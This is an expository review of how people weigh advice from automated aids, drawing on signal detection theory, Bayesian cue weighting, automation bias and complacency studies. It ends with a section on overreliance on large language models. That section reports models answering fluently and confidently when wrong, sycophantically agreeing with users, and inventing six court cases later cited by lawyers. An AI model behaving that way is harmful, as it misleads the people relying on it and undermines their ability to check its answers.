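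Researchers could apply the same method to Patton's ship task. If a correct answer earned 10 cents and the aid raised the chance of one by 17 percentage points, a participant who left it off would lose an average of 1.7 cents per trial. They could then offer to pay participants different amounts to work with the aid on, making clear that the payment did not depend on their answers. Someone who would accept half a cent per trial to use the aid, but left it off when it was worth 1.7 cents, would be giving up more money than avoiding the effort was worth to them.

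In the soldier experiments, effort cannot explain why students refused the better detector, because they had already judged every slide when they chose.

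## How well do operators weigh an aid's advice, case by case?

An operator who sees an aid's verdict on every case can combine it with their own judgement instead of choosing between the two. In laboratory tests, people usually give the aid's verdict some weight, but too little. With a very accurate aid, they often make more errors than they would by copying its answers.

### Evidence and a cutoff

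To measure this shortfall, researchers need to know how well a person could do with the same aid. They take this standard from signal detection theory, which describes decisions based on uncertain evidence between two possibilities, such as a knife being present or absent.

Suppose we could give each X-ray image a number for how strongly it suggests a knife to a baggage screener. Images with knives would score higher on average, but some images without knives would score higher than some with them, because an umbrella handle can look more like a knife than a knife seen edge-on does. The screener has to set a cutoff and answer "present" for every image that scores above it.

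Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A screener who lowers the cutoff finds more knives and raises more false alarms, but d′ stays the same. Researchers calculate it from the share of targets the screener finds (the hit rate) and the share of harmless images the screener wrongly flags (the false-alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

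Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If half the images contain a target and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best cutoff is halfway between the two averages. A screener with a d′ of 1.5 will then be right 77 per cent of the time, and one with a d′ of 2.0 will be right 84 per cent of the time.

### Multiplying the odds

The best way to use an aid follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability after seeing new evidence. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the operator should answer "present" when:

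odds before looking × weight of own evidence × weight of the aid's verdict > 1

The weight of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is when a target is present than when there is none. Suppose an aid gives the verdict "present" for 90 per cent of targets and 10 per cent of non-targets. A "present" verdict then has a weight of 9, and an "absent" verdict has a weight of one ninth. If a target is as likely to be present as absent, the odds before looking are 1, so the operator should accept a "present" verdict unless their own evidence favours "absent" by more than 9 to 1.

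If only one case in 100 contains a target, the odds after the aid's "present" are only 1 to 11 (1/99 × 9), and the operator should answer "absent" unless their own evidence for a target is stronger than 11 to 1. Unequal costs change the number on the right of the rule. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the product has to exceed only one twentieth, and the operator should act on the aid's "present" unless their own evidence clearly favors "absent".

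Robinson and Sorkin described this strategy in 1985 as a contingent criterion model, in which the operator lowers their cutoff after the aid's verdict of "present" and raises it after "absent". *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the best shift as the natural logarithm of the verdict's weight, divided by the operator's own d′. With the 90 per cent aid and a d′ of 1.5, each shift is about 1.46 standard deviations.

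An operator who makes these shifts will be right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent alone and 90 per cent for the aid. They will overrule the aid in fewer than 4 per cent of cases, correcting about a quarter of its errors and wrongly rejecting about 1 per cent of its correct verdicts. When an aid is much more accurate than its operator, the best way to use it is therefore very similar to always following its advice.

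### What two sources can achieve together

An aid that also reports how strong its evidence is gives the operator more to work with. Let x₁ and x₂ be the operator's and the aid's evidence, each measured from the midpoint between its two averages. The logarithm of each source's weight is its d′ multiplied by x. Multiplying weights is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best decision depends on the sum d′₁x₁ + d′₂x₂. If the two sources err independently, the average of this sum differs by d′₁² + d′₂² between targets and non-targets, and its standard deviation is the square root of the same amount. Dividing one by the other gives the sensitivity of the pair:

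d′(combined) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Sensitivities of 1.5 and 2.0 therefore combine to 2.5. Separately they give accuracies of 77 and 84 per cent, and together they give 89 per cent. If the aid gave only "present" or "absent", the best operator would reach 87 per cent.

This result depends heavily on the screener and the aid having independent evidence. If the same umbrella handles fool both, the second opinion adds less. With a correlation of 0.5 between their evidence, the pair would reach only 85 per cent, barely better than the aid alone.

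The best setting for an aid also depends on who works with it. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed automated factories, flight decks and control rooms where an automatic system alerts a human monitor. Dzindolet and colleagues report that Sorkin and Woods found the cutoff that worked best for the aid alone did not work best for the aid and human together.

For example, suppose that 100 of 200 parts are faulty. With a strict setting, an alarm misses 20 faulty parts and wrongly flags 5 good ones, for a total of 25 errors. With a looser setting, it misses 5 and wrongly flags 25, for a total of 30. If an inspector then examines every flagged part, confirms all the real faults and clears nine in ten of the false alarms, the alarm and inspector together make about 20 errors with the strict setting and between 7 and 8 with the looser one. The looser setting's advantage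 depends on the inspector continuing to check every alarm, and frequent false alarms can lead the inspector to stop doing so.

### How far people fall short

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's decisions with this standard. In three experiments, 113 people played geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral. Each sample was a square of random blue and orange dots, and participants had to decide which colour was more common. On average, 52 per cent of the dots were one colour. Participants judged 100 samples alone and 100 with an aid, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

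The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time. In the first and third experiments, the aid gave a rating with its answer, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that higher ratings meant stronger evidence. In the second, it gave only the colour.

On average, participants were right about 84 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the aid. They would have reached 93 per cent by copying it, and someone with their typical sensitivity could have reached about 96 per cent by combining the ratings with their own evidence.

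Bartlett and McCarley also calculated how sensitive each participant would have been under seven simple strategies. The table gives the results for all three experiments together.

| Strategy | Participants' d′ compared with the strategy's |
|---|---|
| Combine graded evidence with the best weights | 1.00 lower |
| Combine graded evidence with equal weights | 0.92 lower |
| Shift the cutoff by the best amount after each verdict | 0.69 lower |
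| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | 0.46 lower |
| Always follow whichever is more sensitive | 0.29 lower |
| Follow the aid in 93 per cent of disagreements | 0.11 lower |
| Toss a coin over every disagreement | 0.27 higher |

Participants clearly outperformed only the coin toss. Their performance was closest to that of someone who follows the aid in 93 per cent of disagreements, and the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance. But participants can't have used exactly this strategy, because their answers moved much less towards the aid's verdicts than it requires.

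The ratings made no detectable difference to how much the aid helped. It raised d′ by 0.48 in the first experiment and by 0.55 in the second, which had no ratings. Participants wasted a lot of the information in the ratings. Given how the researchers generated them, a rating of 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid was right, while a rating of 0.2 meant odds of less than 2 to 1. A participant who copied the aid whenever the rating was above 0.5, and otherwise relied on their own judgement, would have been right almost 96 per cent of the time.

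Participants didn't know what each number meant, so they had no obvious reason to pick 0.5. But in Bartlett and McCarley's *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, people used the aid no better when it showed its confidence more clearly, as a percentage or as odds such as 39 to 1. Difficulty finding the right weights is also an unlikely explanation, since equal weights would have worked nearly as well as the best ones. Bartlett and McCarley suggest people may have ignored the ratings to save the effort of reading and remembering them.

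The third experiment added a score of plus or minus five points for each answer. The aid raised d′ by 0.58, not reliably more than before. Everyone received 10 Australian dollars whatever their score. A participant who found copying the aid dull lost about three correct answers in 100 by judging the samples personally, and may have thought this worthwhile. These results are therefore clearer evidence of poor performance than of irrationality.

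### Moving the cutoff by half

Robinson and Sorkin's model can describe the participants' decisions if it assumes they shifted their cutoffs too little. Bartlett and McCarley estimated that cutoffs moved by about 0.54 after an "orange" verdict and 0.60 after a "blue" one, whereas the best shift was about 1.19 in each case.

An operator who shifts their cutoff too little can do worse than the aid alone. The earlier operator, with a d′ of 1.5 and a 90 per cent aid, will be right 89 per cent of the time if they shift their cutoff only half as far as they should. They may feel that they are using the aid well, because they would be right only 77 per cent of the time without it, but the aid alone is right 90 per cent of the time.

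Another model, which fitted the data equally well, assumes that each person settles disagreements by following the aid some fixed proportion of the time, regardless of how sure they are. Such an operator ignores their own evidence about which cases to overrule. An operator who shifts a cutoff does use that evidence and overrules the aid mainly when it is strong, which is sensible even if they do it too often.

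Bartlett and McCarley prefer the cutoff model because the other model fits only if people's rates of following the aid are spread evenly between never and always, which they find unlikely. This reason is weak because people differ widely in their use of automation elsewhere. They also propose a better test, in which researchers would vary the strength of the images and check whether people overrule the aid more often when they can see the answer clearly.

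Better evidence for the cutoff model comes from tasks without an aid. When targets become rarer or one kind of error becomes more serious, people also move their cutoffs in the right direction but too little. Disuse of an aid may therefore come partly from a general reluctance to move cutoffs rather than from a special distrust of machines.

The shortfall also appears in tasks closer to real work. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people searched coloured X-ray images for knives with an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. Their performance was closest to what they would achieve by tossing a coin whenever they and the aid disagreed. That strategy's accuracy is halfway between the person's and the aid's, so a screener who was right 75 per cent of the time alone would reach only 84 per cent. Performance was similar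 across three experiments that varied when the aid's verdict appeared, how certain people were about the target, and how common knives were. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) also found that people used the aid about as efficiently as the least efficient strategies tested.

### Why people use better aids less efficiently

If people give every aid a modest weight, they should use poor aids well but underuse good ones. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 per cent of the time. People's use of the 60 per cent aid was close to the best possible, though it did not improve their decisions. The better aids improved people's decisions, but people got a much smaller share of the available benefit.

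If each aid makes both kinds of error at the same rate, the correct weights for the three aids' verdicts are 1.5, 5.7 and 24. Someone who gave every aid a weight of 2 would be nearly right about the worst one, but that weight would be far too low for the best. Near-perfect use of a poor aid is therefore weak evidence of skill, because the person may treat all aids in much the same way.

Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the difficulty of the task as well as the aid's reliability. Their 127 participants always fell short of the best strategy, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. Difficulty matters because, under the formula for the best shift, halving an operator's d′ doubles the distance the cutoff should move. Operators with weak evidence of their own should rarely overrule a reliable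 aid. The result is compatible with earlier findings that people depend more on always-present aids in harder tasks, because the increase may still be too small.

People respond to an aid's reliability. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another whether a school should close because of snow. The school was supposed to close if more than six inches fell, and participants had an automated forecast that was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Trust, dependence and accuracy were all higher with the better forecast, but people tended to depend on it less than they should have. Some of the shortfall may reflect which mistake they thought was worse, since someone who fears an open school in deep snow more than a needless closure may sensibly close it on a forecast of five inches.

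### Errors when the aid is wrong

The soldier-detection experiment in which students saw the aid's verdict first seems to contradict these results. Students' probability of error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, from which Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that misuse was more common than disuse. This inference fails for someone who rightly follows the aid every time, as the opening section showed, and it also fails if students can sometimes recognise the aid's mistakes.

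Suppose a student working alone errs on 20 per cent of slides. The table shows how often this student would err when making the best possible use of the aid, at each of the three levels of accuracy the researchers used.

| Aid's accuracy | Errors when the aid is right | Errors when the aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 27% |
| 75% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 2% | 68% |

Even a student who used the aid as well as possible would therefore err more often when it was wrong than when it was right, and this difference should grow as the aid improved. The reported figures for the 60 per cent aid almost exactly match what good use would produce. For the 75 and 90 per cent aids, the figures suggest that students followed the aid too little, the opposite of what the researchers concluded.

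Counting errors leads to the same conclusion. If the reported probabilities also held for students with the 90 per cent aid, those students would have made about 15 errors per 100 slides, 12 when the aid was right and 3 when it was wrong. If they had always copied the aid, they would have made only 10. More of their errors would have come when the aid was right because there were nine times as many such slides, even though an error was less likely on each one.

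These calculations are approximate. The 20 per cent figure is an assumption, and the researchers estimated error probabilities from students' confidence ratings instead of counting wrong answers. The pattern could still be misuse if students working alone were much more accurate than these figures suggest. Testing this would require each student's unaided accuracy and separate results for each aid.

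Dzindolet and colleagues found mostly disuse in the coupon experiments. They attributed the difference between this result and the misuse found in other experiments to automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's verdict replace one's own search, which can occur only when the verdict comes first. But they measured misuse by errors on single slides and disuse by a choice between two total scores, so the change of measure could have produced the difference. In the baggage-screening experiments, which used the same measure throughout, performance was similar when the timing of the aid's verdict changed.

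### Scores that no one can reach

Newer research on AI advice has a similar problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure appropriate reliance. The review uses the outcome standard, defining appropriate reliance as accepting AI advice only when it is correct. Under this definition, a person who accepts all the advice of a highly accurate system counts as relying on it inappropriately.

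*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a common pair of measures that require people to answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their first answer, out of those where it was right and the AI was wrong. Asking for a first answer is an improvement because it separates following advice from already agreeing with it. A score of 1 on both measures is supposed to be ideal.

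No one can reach that ideal when the evidence is uncertain. The table applies the measures to the operator with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time.

| What the operator does | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 0 | 1 | 77% |
| Shifts the cutoff half as far as they should | 0.70 | 0.66 | 89% |
| Always follows the aid | 1 | 0 | 90% |
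| Makes the best use of the aid | 0.94 | 0.31 | 91% |

The operator who shifts the cutoff half as far as they should has the highest average of the two scores and seems the best balanced, but is less accurate than one who always follows the aid. The best operator would look overreliant, because they give up a correct answer in more than two-thirds of the cases where the aid is wrong. Training people to raise their self-reliance score could make their decisions worse.

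### Telling good advice from bad

An operator may accept advice too readily or too rarely, or may be unable to tell good advice from bad. Signal detection theory can distinguish these failings if one treats correct advice as the signal. Accepting correct advice is then a hit, and accepting incorrect advice is a false alarm. Sensitivity is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, while the cutoff reflects how inclined the operator is to accept advice in general.

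*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students carried out 200 missions, choosing between two uninhabited vehicles with the help of a system that was right 75 per cent of the time. They had up to 25 seconds to examine the vehicles' speed, fuel use and visibility. In half the missions, the display also showed how the system had reached its recommendation.

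With this extra information, students accepted good advice and rejected bad advice more accurately, and they worked faster. In two earlier experiments that the paper reviews, similar displays also made people more inclined to agree with the aid, and most of the benefit came from accepting more of the correct advice. A simple count of agreements would not have separated this greater inclination to agree from the improvement in accuracy.

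The researchers also told some students whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. When its confidence was lower, students rejected more of both the incorrect and the correct advice. They didn't get better at spotting errors, so there was no overall gain.

An invented example shows how to measure how much each failing reduces accuracy. Suppose a system is right 75 per cent of the time, and one operator accepts 90 per cent of its correct advice and 60 per cent of its incorrect advice. A second operator accepts 75 per cent of the correct advice and 36 per cent of the incorrect advice. Both distinguish correct from incorrect advice about equally well (d′ ≈ 1.03), but the first, who accepts advice more readily, makes the right choice in 77.5 per cent of cases. The second does so in about 72 per cent, which is less than the 75 per cent that accepting all the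 advice would achieve.

An operator with the same ability but the best cutoff would accept 94 per cent of the correct advice and 71 per cent of the incorrect advice, and would be right 78 per cent of the time. The sceptical operator therefore loses about 6 percentage points of accuracy by being too reluctant to agree. Doing better than 78 per cent would require better information about individual cases or more skill in using it.

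### Forgetting how rare the target is

Operators can also go wrong by ignoring how likely something was before they saw the evidence, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a mammogram that detects 80 per cent of breast cancers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy women. A positive result therefore has a weight of 8 (80 divided by 10). If only 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, a positive result raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7 per cent. People, including many doctors, often give a much higher figure.

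Their own experiment tested whether an AI can make this error worse. In an online study, 46 people judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data, and the other on data with too many dengue cases.

The unbalanced data made it harder for participants to rely on the AI appropriately, while their reliance improved over time with the balanced version. Von Felten and colleagues also found that the AI's bias and people's neglect of base rates reinforced each other. This makes sense, because someone who forgets that dengue is rare has less reason to be suspicious when an AI diagnoses it often.

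The sample was small, and the reliance scores have the weakness described above. Von Felten and colleagues also argue for describing base rates in words such as "rarely", to spare people the arithmetic. But "rarely" could mean one patient in 20 or one in 10,000, and the best answer may differ between the two.

AI systems that report a probability create a further difficulty, because that probability already includes a base rate. Suppose a tool is trained on data in which half the patients had dengue, and it gives a new patient an 80 per cent chance of having it, or odds of 4 to 1. Even if that figure is correct for a population like the training data, in a clinic where one patient in 100 has dengue the odds should be 4 to 99, or about 4 per cent. A doctor can make this correction only if they know how common dengue was in the training data.

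## Why do operators depend on automation when they should not?

People usually give too little weight to an automated aid's advice, yet they also make mistakes by following aids that they would not have made alone. Both can happen because an aid may change what people look at before they weigh the evidence. For example, a baggage screener who waits for the detector to flag a bag may never search the image herself, leaving her with no evidence of her own to check the detector's result against.

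In 1996, Mosier and Skitka named this tendency automation bias and proposed three explanations, which Dzindolet and colleagues used as the basis for their 2001 framework. Operators may follow the machine to save mental effort, treat it as a greater authority than themselves, or feel less responsible for the result because they share the work with it.

These explanations lead to different predictions. An operator who is saving effort should stop following bad advice once the evidence against it is easy to see, while one who defers to authority should keep following it. If shared responsibility is the cause, operators should take more care when someone holds them accountable. The evidence is strongest for the effort explanation. People who follow a machine's bad advice more often do so because they didn't look at the evidence than because they looked and deferred to the machine.

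### Missing what the aid misses

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

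The aid gave the right instruction for 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Operators make an omission error when they fail to notice an event because the aid did not announce it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

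| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid did better overall, so depending on it to some extent was not a mistake. But they missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce, while the other group missed only 3 per cent of them. Only one student followed none of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. Someone who obeyed every instruction and did nothing else would have scored 88, almost exactly the students' average.

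Not checking every instruction against the gauges could have saved the students attention, since tracking the target needed constant attention and checking would have taken about 16 glances for each wrong instruction caught. But the students with the aid tracked the target no better than the others and did not find the work any easier, so if they did save attention, they gained little from it. Their tracking may have improved by too little to detect, but any such gain would have to be weighed against six extra errors.

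### Not looking, or looking and deferring

The authority explanation starts from people's high opinion of machines. In the coupon experiments, students who had not yet worked with a detector expected it to make far fewer errors than another person would. An operator with that opinion might conclude that a gauge is wrong when it contradicts the computer.

Some of Skitka's results fit this explanation. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. However, the students generally underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it actually announced 94 per cent. They also knew that the gauges were always right, so anyone who read a gauge had no good reason to believe the aid instead.

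Skitka tested the explanation more directly by having people choose between the two sources. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other failing. They chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and each time they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were (90, 80 or 50 per cent). Each choice scored +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, and they split about evenly when the two were equally reliable.

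Two further studies, one about a car and one about a nuclear power station, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen because people fail to check other sources, not because they check them and discount what they find.

This is good evidence against a general deference to computers, but deference could still matter in a cockpit. The students had time to think, nothing else to do and both reliability figures in front of them. An operator in a cockpit has to find the second source and may have only a vague idea of how reliable either one is. Averages can also hide differences between people, and in the aircraft study many students leaned towards either the computer or the gauges.

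In the car and reactor studies, students did show a different preference. They tended to act when one source called for action and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. In the reactor study, they shut the reactor down in about 68 per cent of these cases, whether the warning came from the computer or from the gauges. The preference was stronger when failing to shut it down could release radioactivity. In the car study, students were more willing to pull over in a safe neighbourhood than in a dangerous one.

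Skitka counts this as a bias, since students sometimes acted on the less reliable source. But the right choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that the reactor is as likely to be overheating as not, and that an 80 per cent reliable computer reports overheating while a 90 per cent reliable gauge does not. If the two err independently, the odds of overheating are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent. Shutting down is still the better choice if an overheated reactor would do more than two and a quarter times as much harm as a needless shutdown. With radioactivity at stake, the students were probably right, and it isn't automation bias to act on a doubtful alarm because ignoring it could be disastrous.

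In another of the five studies, Skitka tested ways to make people check the aid's instructions, giving 144 students one of three kinds of training for the flight task. Those who learned that they could check the instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those who learned that they must check them followed 3.31, which was not reliably fewer. A third group, who also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids and what errors this causes, followed 2.59. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction had no effect.

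None of the training reduced omission errors. This fits the effort explanation, because an operator can check an instruction with one glance but can catch an unannounced event only by scanning the gauges constantly. Learning about the errors may have convinced students that the glance was worthwhile, but it apparently wasn't enough to make them keep scanning.

An aid can also lead operators to consider fewer alternatives. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, in which a computer proposed a poor flight plan to pilots. Many of these pilots explored fewer other plans than pilots who received no proposal. Stopping at the first acceptable plan is a sensible shortcut if the computer's plans are usually good. It fails when the plan is poor, and the pilot can discover that only by doing some of the work the shortcut was meant to save.

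### Sharing the job with a machine

People often work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1989 study that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The responsibility explanation treats the operator and the machine as a small group of this kind.

Dzindolet and colleagues take the details from the psychologist James Shepperd's theory that people's effort depends on whether they think the group needs it, whether they expect the group's success to bring a reward, and whether the reward is worth the work. In an experiment by Harkins and Petty (1982), people listed uses for a knife or for a detached doorknob, alone or in groups of nine. The groups loafed on the knife but not on the doorknob, apparently because the harder task made each person feel needed.

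An operator's mistakes don't usually go unnoticed in a group of two, the operator and the machine, since anyone can see whose they were. Dzindolet and colleagues therefore expect feeling dispensable to matter more than being able to hide. An operator who thinks the machine is better may feel that their own effort adds little.

If an aid announces 94 of every 100 events, an operator's own search can add at most six, so searching is worth far less than it was without the aid and it is reasonable to search less. But operators shouldn't care less about those six because some of the blame will fall on the machine, since missing them does as much harm as before.

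The evidence for the responsibility explanation is mixed. In the experiment with 80 students, those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors (r = 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). But the students answered after the flights, and one who had followed the aid's instructions might well report having off-loaded responsibility to it. The belief that the aid improved accuracy correlated with errors almost as strongly, so these figures do little to distinguish the responsibility explanation from the authority explanation.

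Skitka's training study also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone.

Adding a second person did not help as much as expected. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. If two people each missed that many independently, they would both miss only about 0.6 of the events. The reason may be social loafing, with each student leaving the gauges to the other, or the co-pilots may have been busy with their sums, or the same events may have been hard for everybody. A companion study at NASA also found automation bias in pairs of pilots, but had no pilots working alone for comparison.

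Holding people accountable should be the clearest test. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits fly airline-type scenarios, and told some of them they would be accountable for their performance.

This made no significant difference to the pilots' performance. The researchers then looked separately at pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever their instructions. That comparison can't show that feeling accountable makes pilots check more, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more often.

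The framework is hard to test on this point because its predictions conflict about whether larger rewards reduce disuse. The timing of the choice may reconcile them, as suggested earlier, but the framework doesn't include timing. It treats effort as an alternative to using the machine, although operators can also put effort into checking the machine or comparing its record with their own. The predictions about task difficulty conflict too. A harder task should make operators feel more needed and so use the machine less, but it should also lower their opinion of their own ability and so make them use it more.

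### Three tasks at once

A related idea is complacency, which means checking automation less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to measure how complacency affects performance. Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunction the automation missed.

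Dzindolet and colleagues describe a study in which automation detected 87.5 per cent of malfunctions for some participants and 56.25 per cent for others. For the rest, it alternated between these rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had a constant rate were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation alternated. This was true even at the lower constant rate, when the automation missed seven of every 16 malfunctions.

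When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and changes in the automation's reliability made no difference. So having an automated monitor was not enough to make them careless, and they missed failures only when they had other work to do.

Singh and colleagues suggested in 1997 that everyone started with about the same trust in the automation and that the changes in reliability made people more sceptical, which could explain why the alternating group did better. It is less clear why people kept trusting a machine that missed almost half the malfunctions. Perhaps they were too busy to notice how many it missed, since they could learn of a missed malfunction only by looking.

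### How much checking is enough?

Even an ideal monitor will miss some failures when the burden of checking outweighs the benefit, as an earlier example showed. Moray and Inagaki therefore argued in 2000 that missed failures do not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to show that people checked less often than an ideal monitor would.

Suppose a malfunction occurs once a minute on average and a warning light stays on for ten seconds. An operator who looks at the light every ten seconds will catch every malfunction, but each look disturbs the tracking task and loses 1 point. If the automation handles 87.5 per cent of malfunctions, it misses one every eight minutes on average, so the operator must look 48 times for each one caught. If it handles 56.25 per cent, it misses one about every 137 seconds, and the operator needs only about 14 looks. The best policy depends on how many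 points the operator loses for failing to catch a malfunction that the automation missed.

| Points lost by missing a failure | Automation right 87.5% of the time | Automation right 56.25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never look | Never look |
| 30 | Never look | Look every 10 seconds |
| 100 | Look every 10 seconds | Look every 10 seconds |

Looking every 20 seconds would halve both the points lost by looking and the number of failures caught, so it is never better than both extremes. When a missed failure loses 30 points, an ideal monitor of the better machine will miss every failure. A researcher who counted only missed failures would call that monitor complacent, but the same behaviour is a serious mistake only when a missed failure loses more, such as 100 points.

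The objection is right that the 1993 experiment did not prove how often participants should have looked, because it did not specify how much weight to give missed failures and poor tracking. But the comparison between groups makes it harder to argue that they were all monitoring well. At its worst, the alternating automation performed exactly as poorly as the constantly poor automation, and a missed failure mattered just as much. The alternating group did have one extra reason to look, which was to find out how the machine was currently performing. Whether that justifies so large a difference depends on the weights that the experiment left unspecified.

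*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best monitoring pattern for a flight simulation of this kind. In its model, the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was, as can happen in the table above when the stakes are very low or very high. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others but became more efficient over time. The paper argues that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency, since growing complacency should have made their monitoring worse.

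That argument counts against the version of complacency in which people check less as their trust grows. It does not show that people were monitoring well, because their pattern of looking was still less efficient than it could have been. They may have been slow to learn how to divide their attention.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argues that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people divide their attention, and that operators need not be lazy or unduly trusting to show either. The review finds both in experts as well as beginners. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Skitka's training study is compatible with that conclusion, since even the best-trained group followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

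The attentional account explains the results better than laziness does, especially the good performance of people with only one task. It doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because a researcher still needs a standard for saying that attention went to the wrong place. Attention would be irrational if it failed to respond to the stakes. Looking less often at a reliable machine because other work needs doing is a sensible shortcut, but it stops being sensible if the operator looks just as rarely after learning that the machine has become unreliable or that a missed failure could now kill someone.

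### When the aid writes in sentences

All three explanations apply more strongly to large language models, which generate text in reply to a user's request. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews why people might accept a model's errors. The models write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong, and they can imitate an expert by supplying citations and a well-ordered answer. Checking a long answer takes work, so people with limited time may accept it without checking.

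People usually need knowledge to sound like experts, so an expert manner is a reasonable sign of competence in a person, but it is a much poorer sign in a model that can write a false answer in the same style as a true one. A user who judges a model's answers by their style is applying a shortcut that worked with people. This is an appraisal error, and an understandable one in someone who has seldom seen a model fail.

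Ibrahim and colleagues also discuss sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, which undermines the usual reason for asking for a second opinion. Suppose a user is 70 per cent sure of an answer and consults a model that they believe is independent and right 80 per cent of the time. If the model agrees, the user should become about 90 per cent sure. But if the model would have agreed with either answer, its agreement gives the user no reason to be more than 70 per cent sure. A user who becomes more confident anyway is reasoning correctly from the false belief that the model's answer was independent of their own.

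Ibrahim and colleagues cite a legal case in which lawyers submitted a brief containing six court cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers did not know that the cases were invented. Saving effort was a poor reason not to check, because looking up six cases is little work compared with the harm of citing fictitious ones to a judge. Either the lawyers did not know that a model could invent a case, and so had misjudged the tool, or they knew and had no good reason to skip the check.

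Such incidents seem to have become more common. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents. The number that all three labelled as overreliance rose as AI use spread, and these cases made up a sustained share of all incidents over the decade to 2025. These counts can't show how often people rely on AI too much, because nobody files a report when accepting an answer turns out well. More use of AI would also produce more incidents even if people were as careful as before.

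Experiments can do better if the task has a right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model's output may be partly correct, or may concern taste or personal life, where there is no agreed standard. Extracting figures from a document avoids that difficulty. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports and checked values that an AI had extracted from the tables, either accepting each value or flagging it as incorrect.

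As with the aids discussed earlier, the number of wrong values people accept is not enough to show misuse. Suppose the AI gets 95 out of 100 values right, and a checker catches three of the five errors but wrongly flags four correct values. The checker has judged 94 values correctly, one fewer than someone who accepted everything without reading. But if a flag only sends the value to a colleague for a second look, the checking was still useful, because three errors would otherwise have gone into the records.

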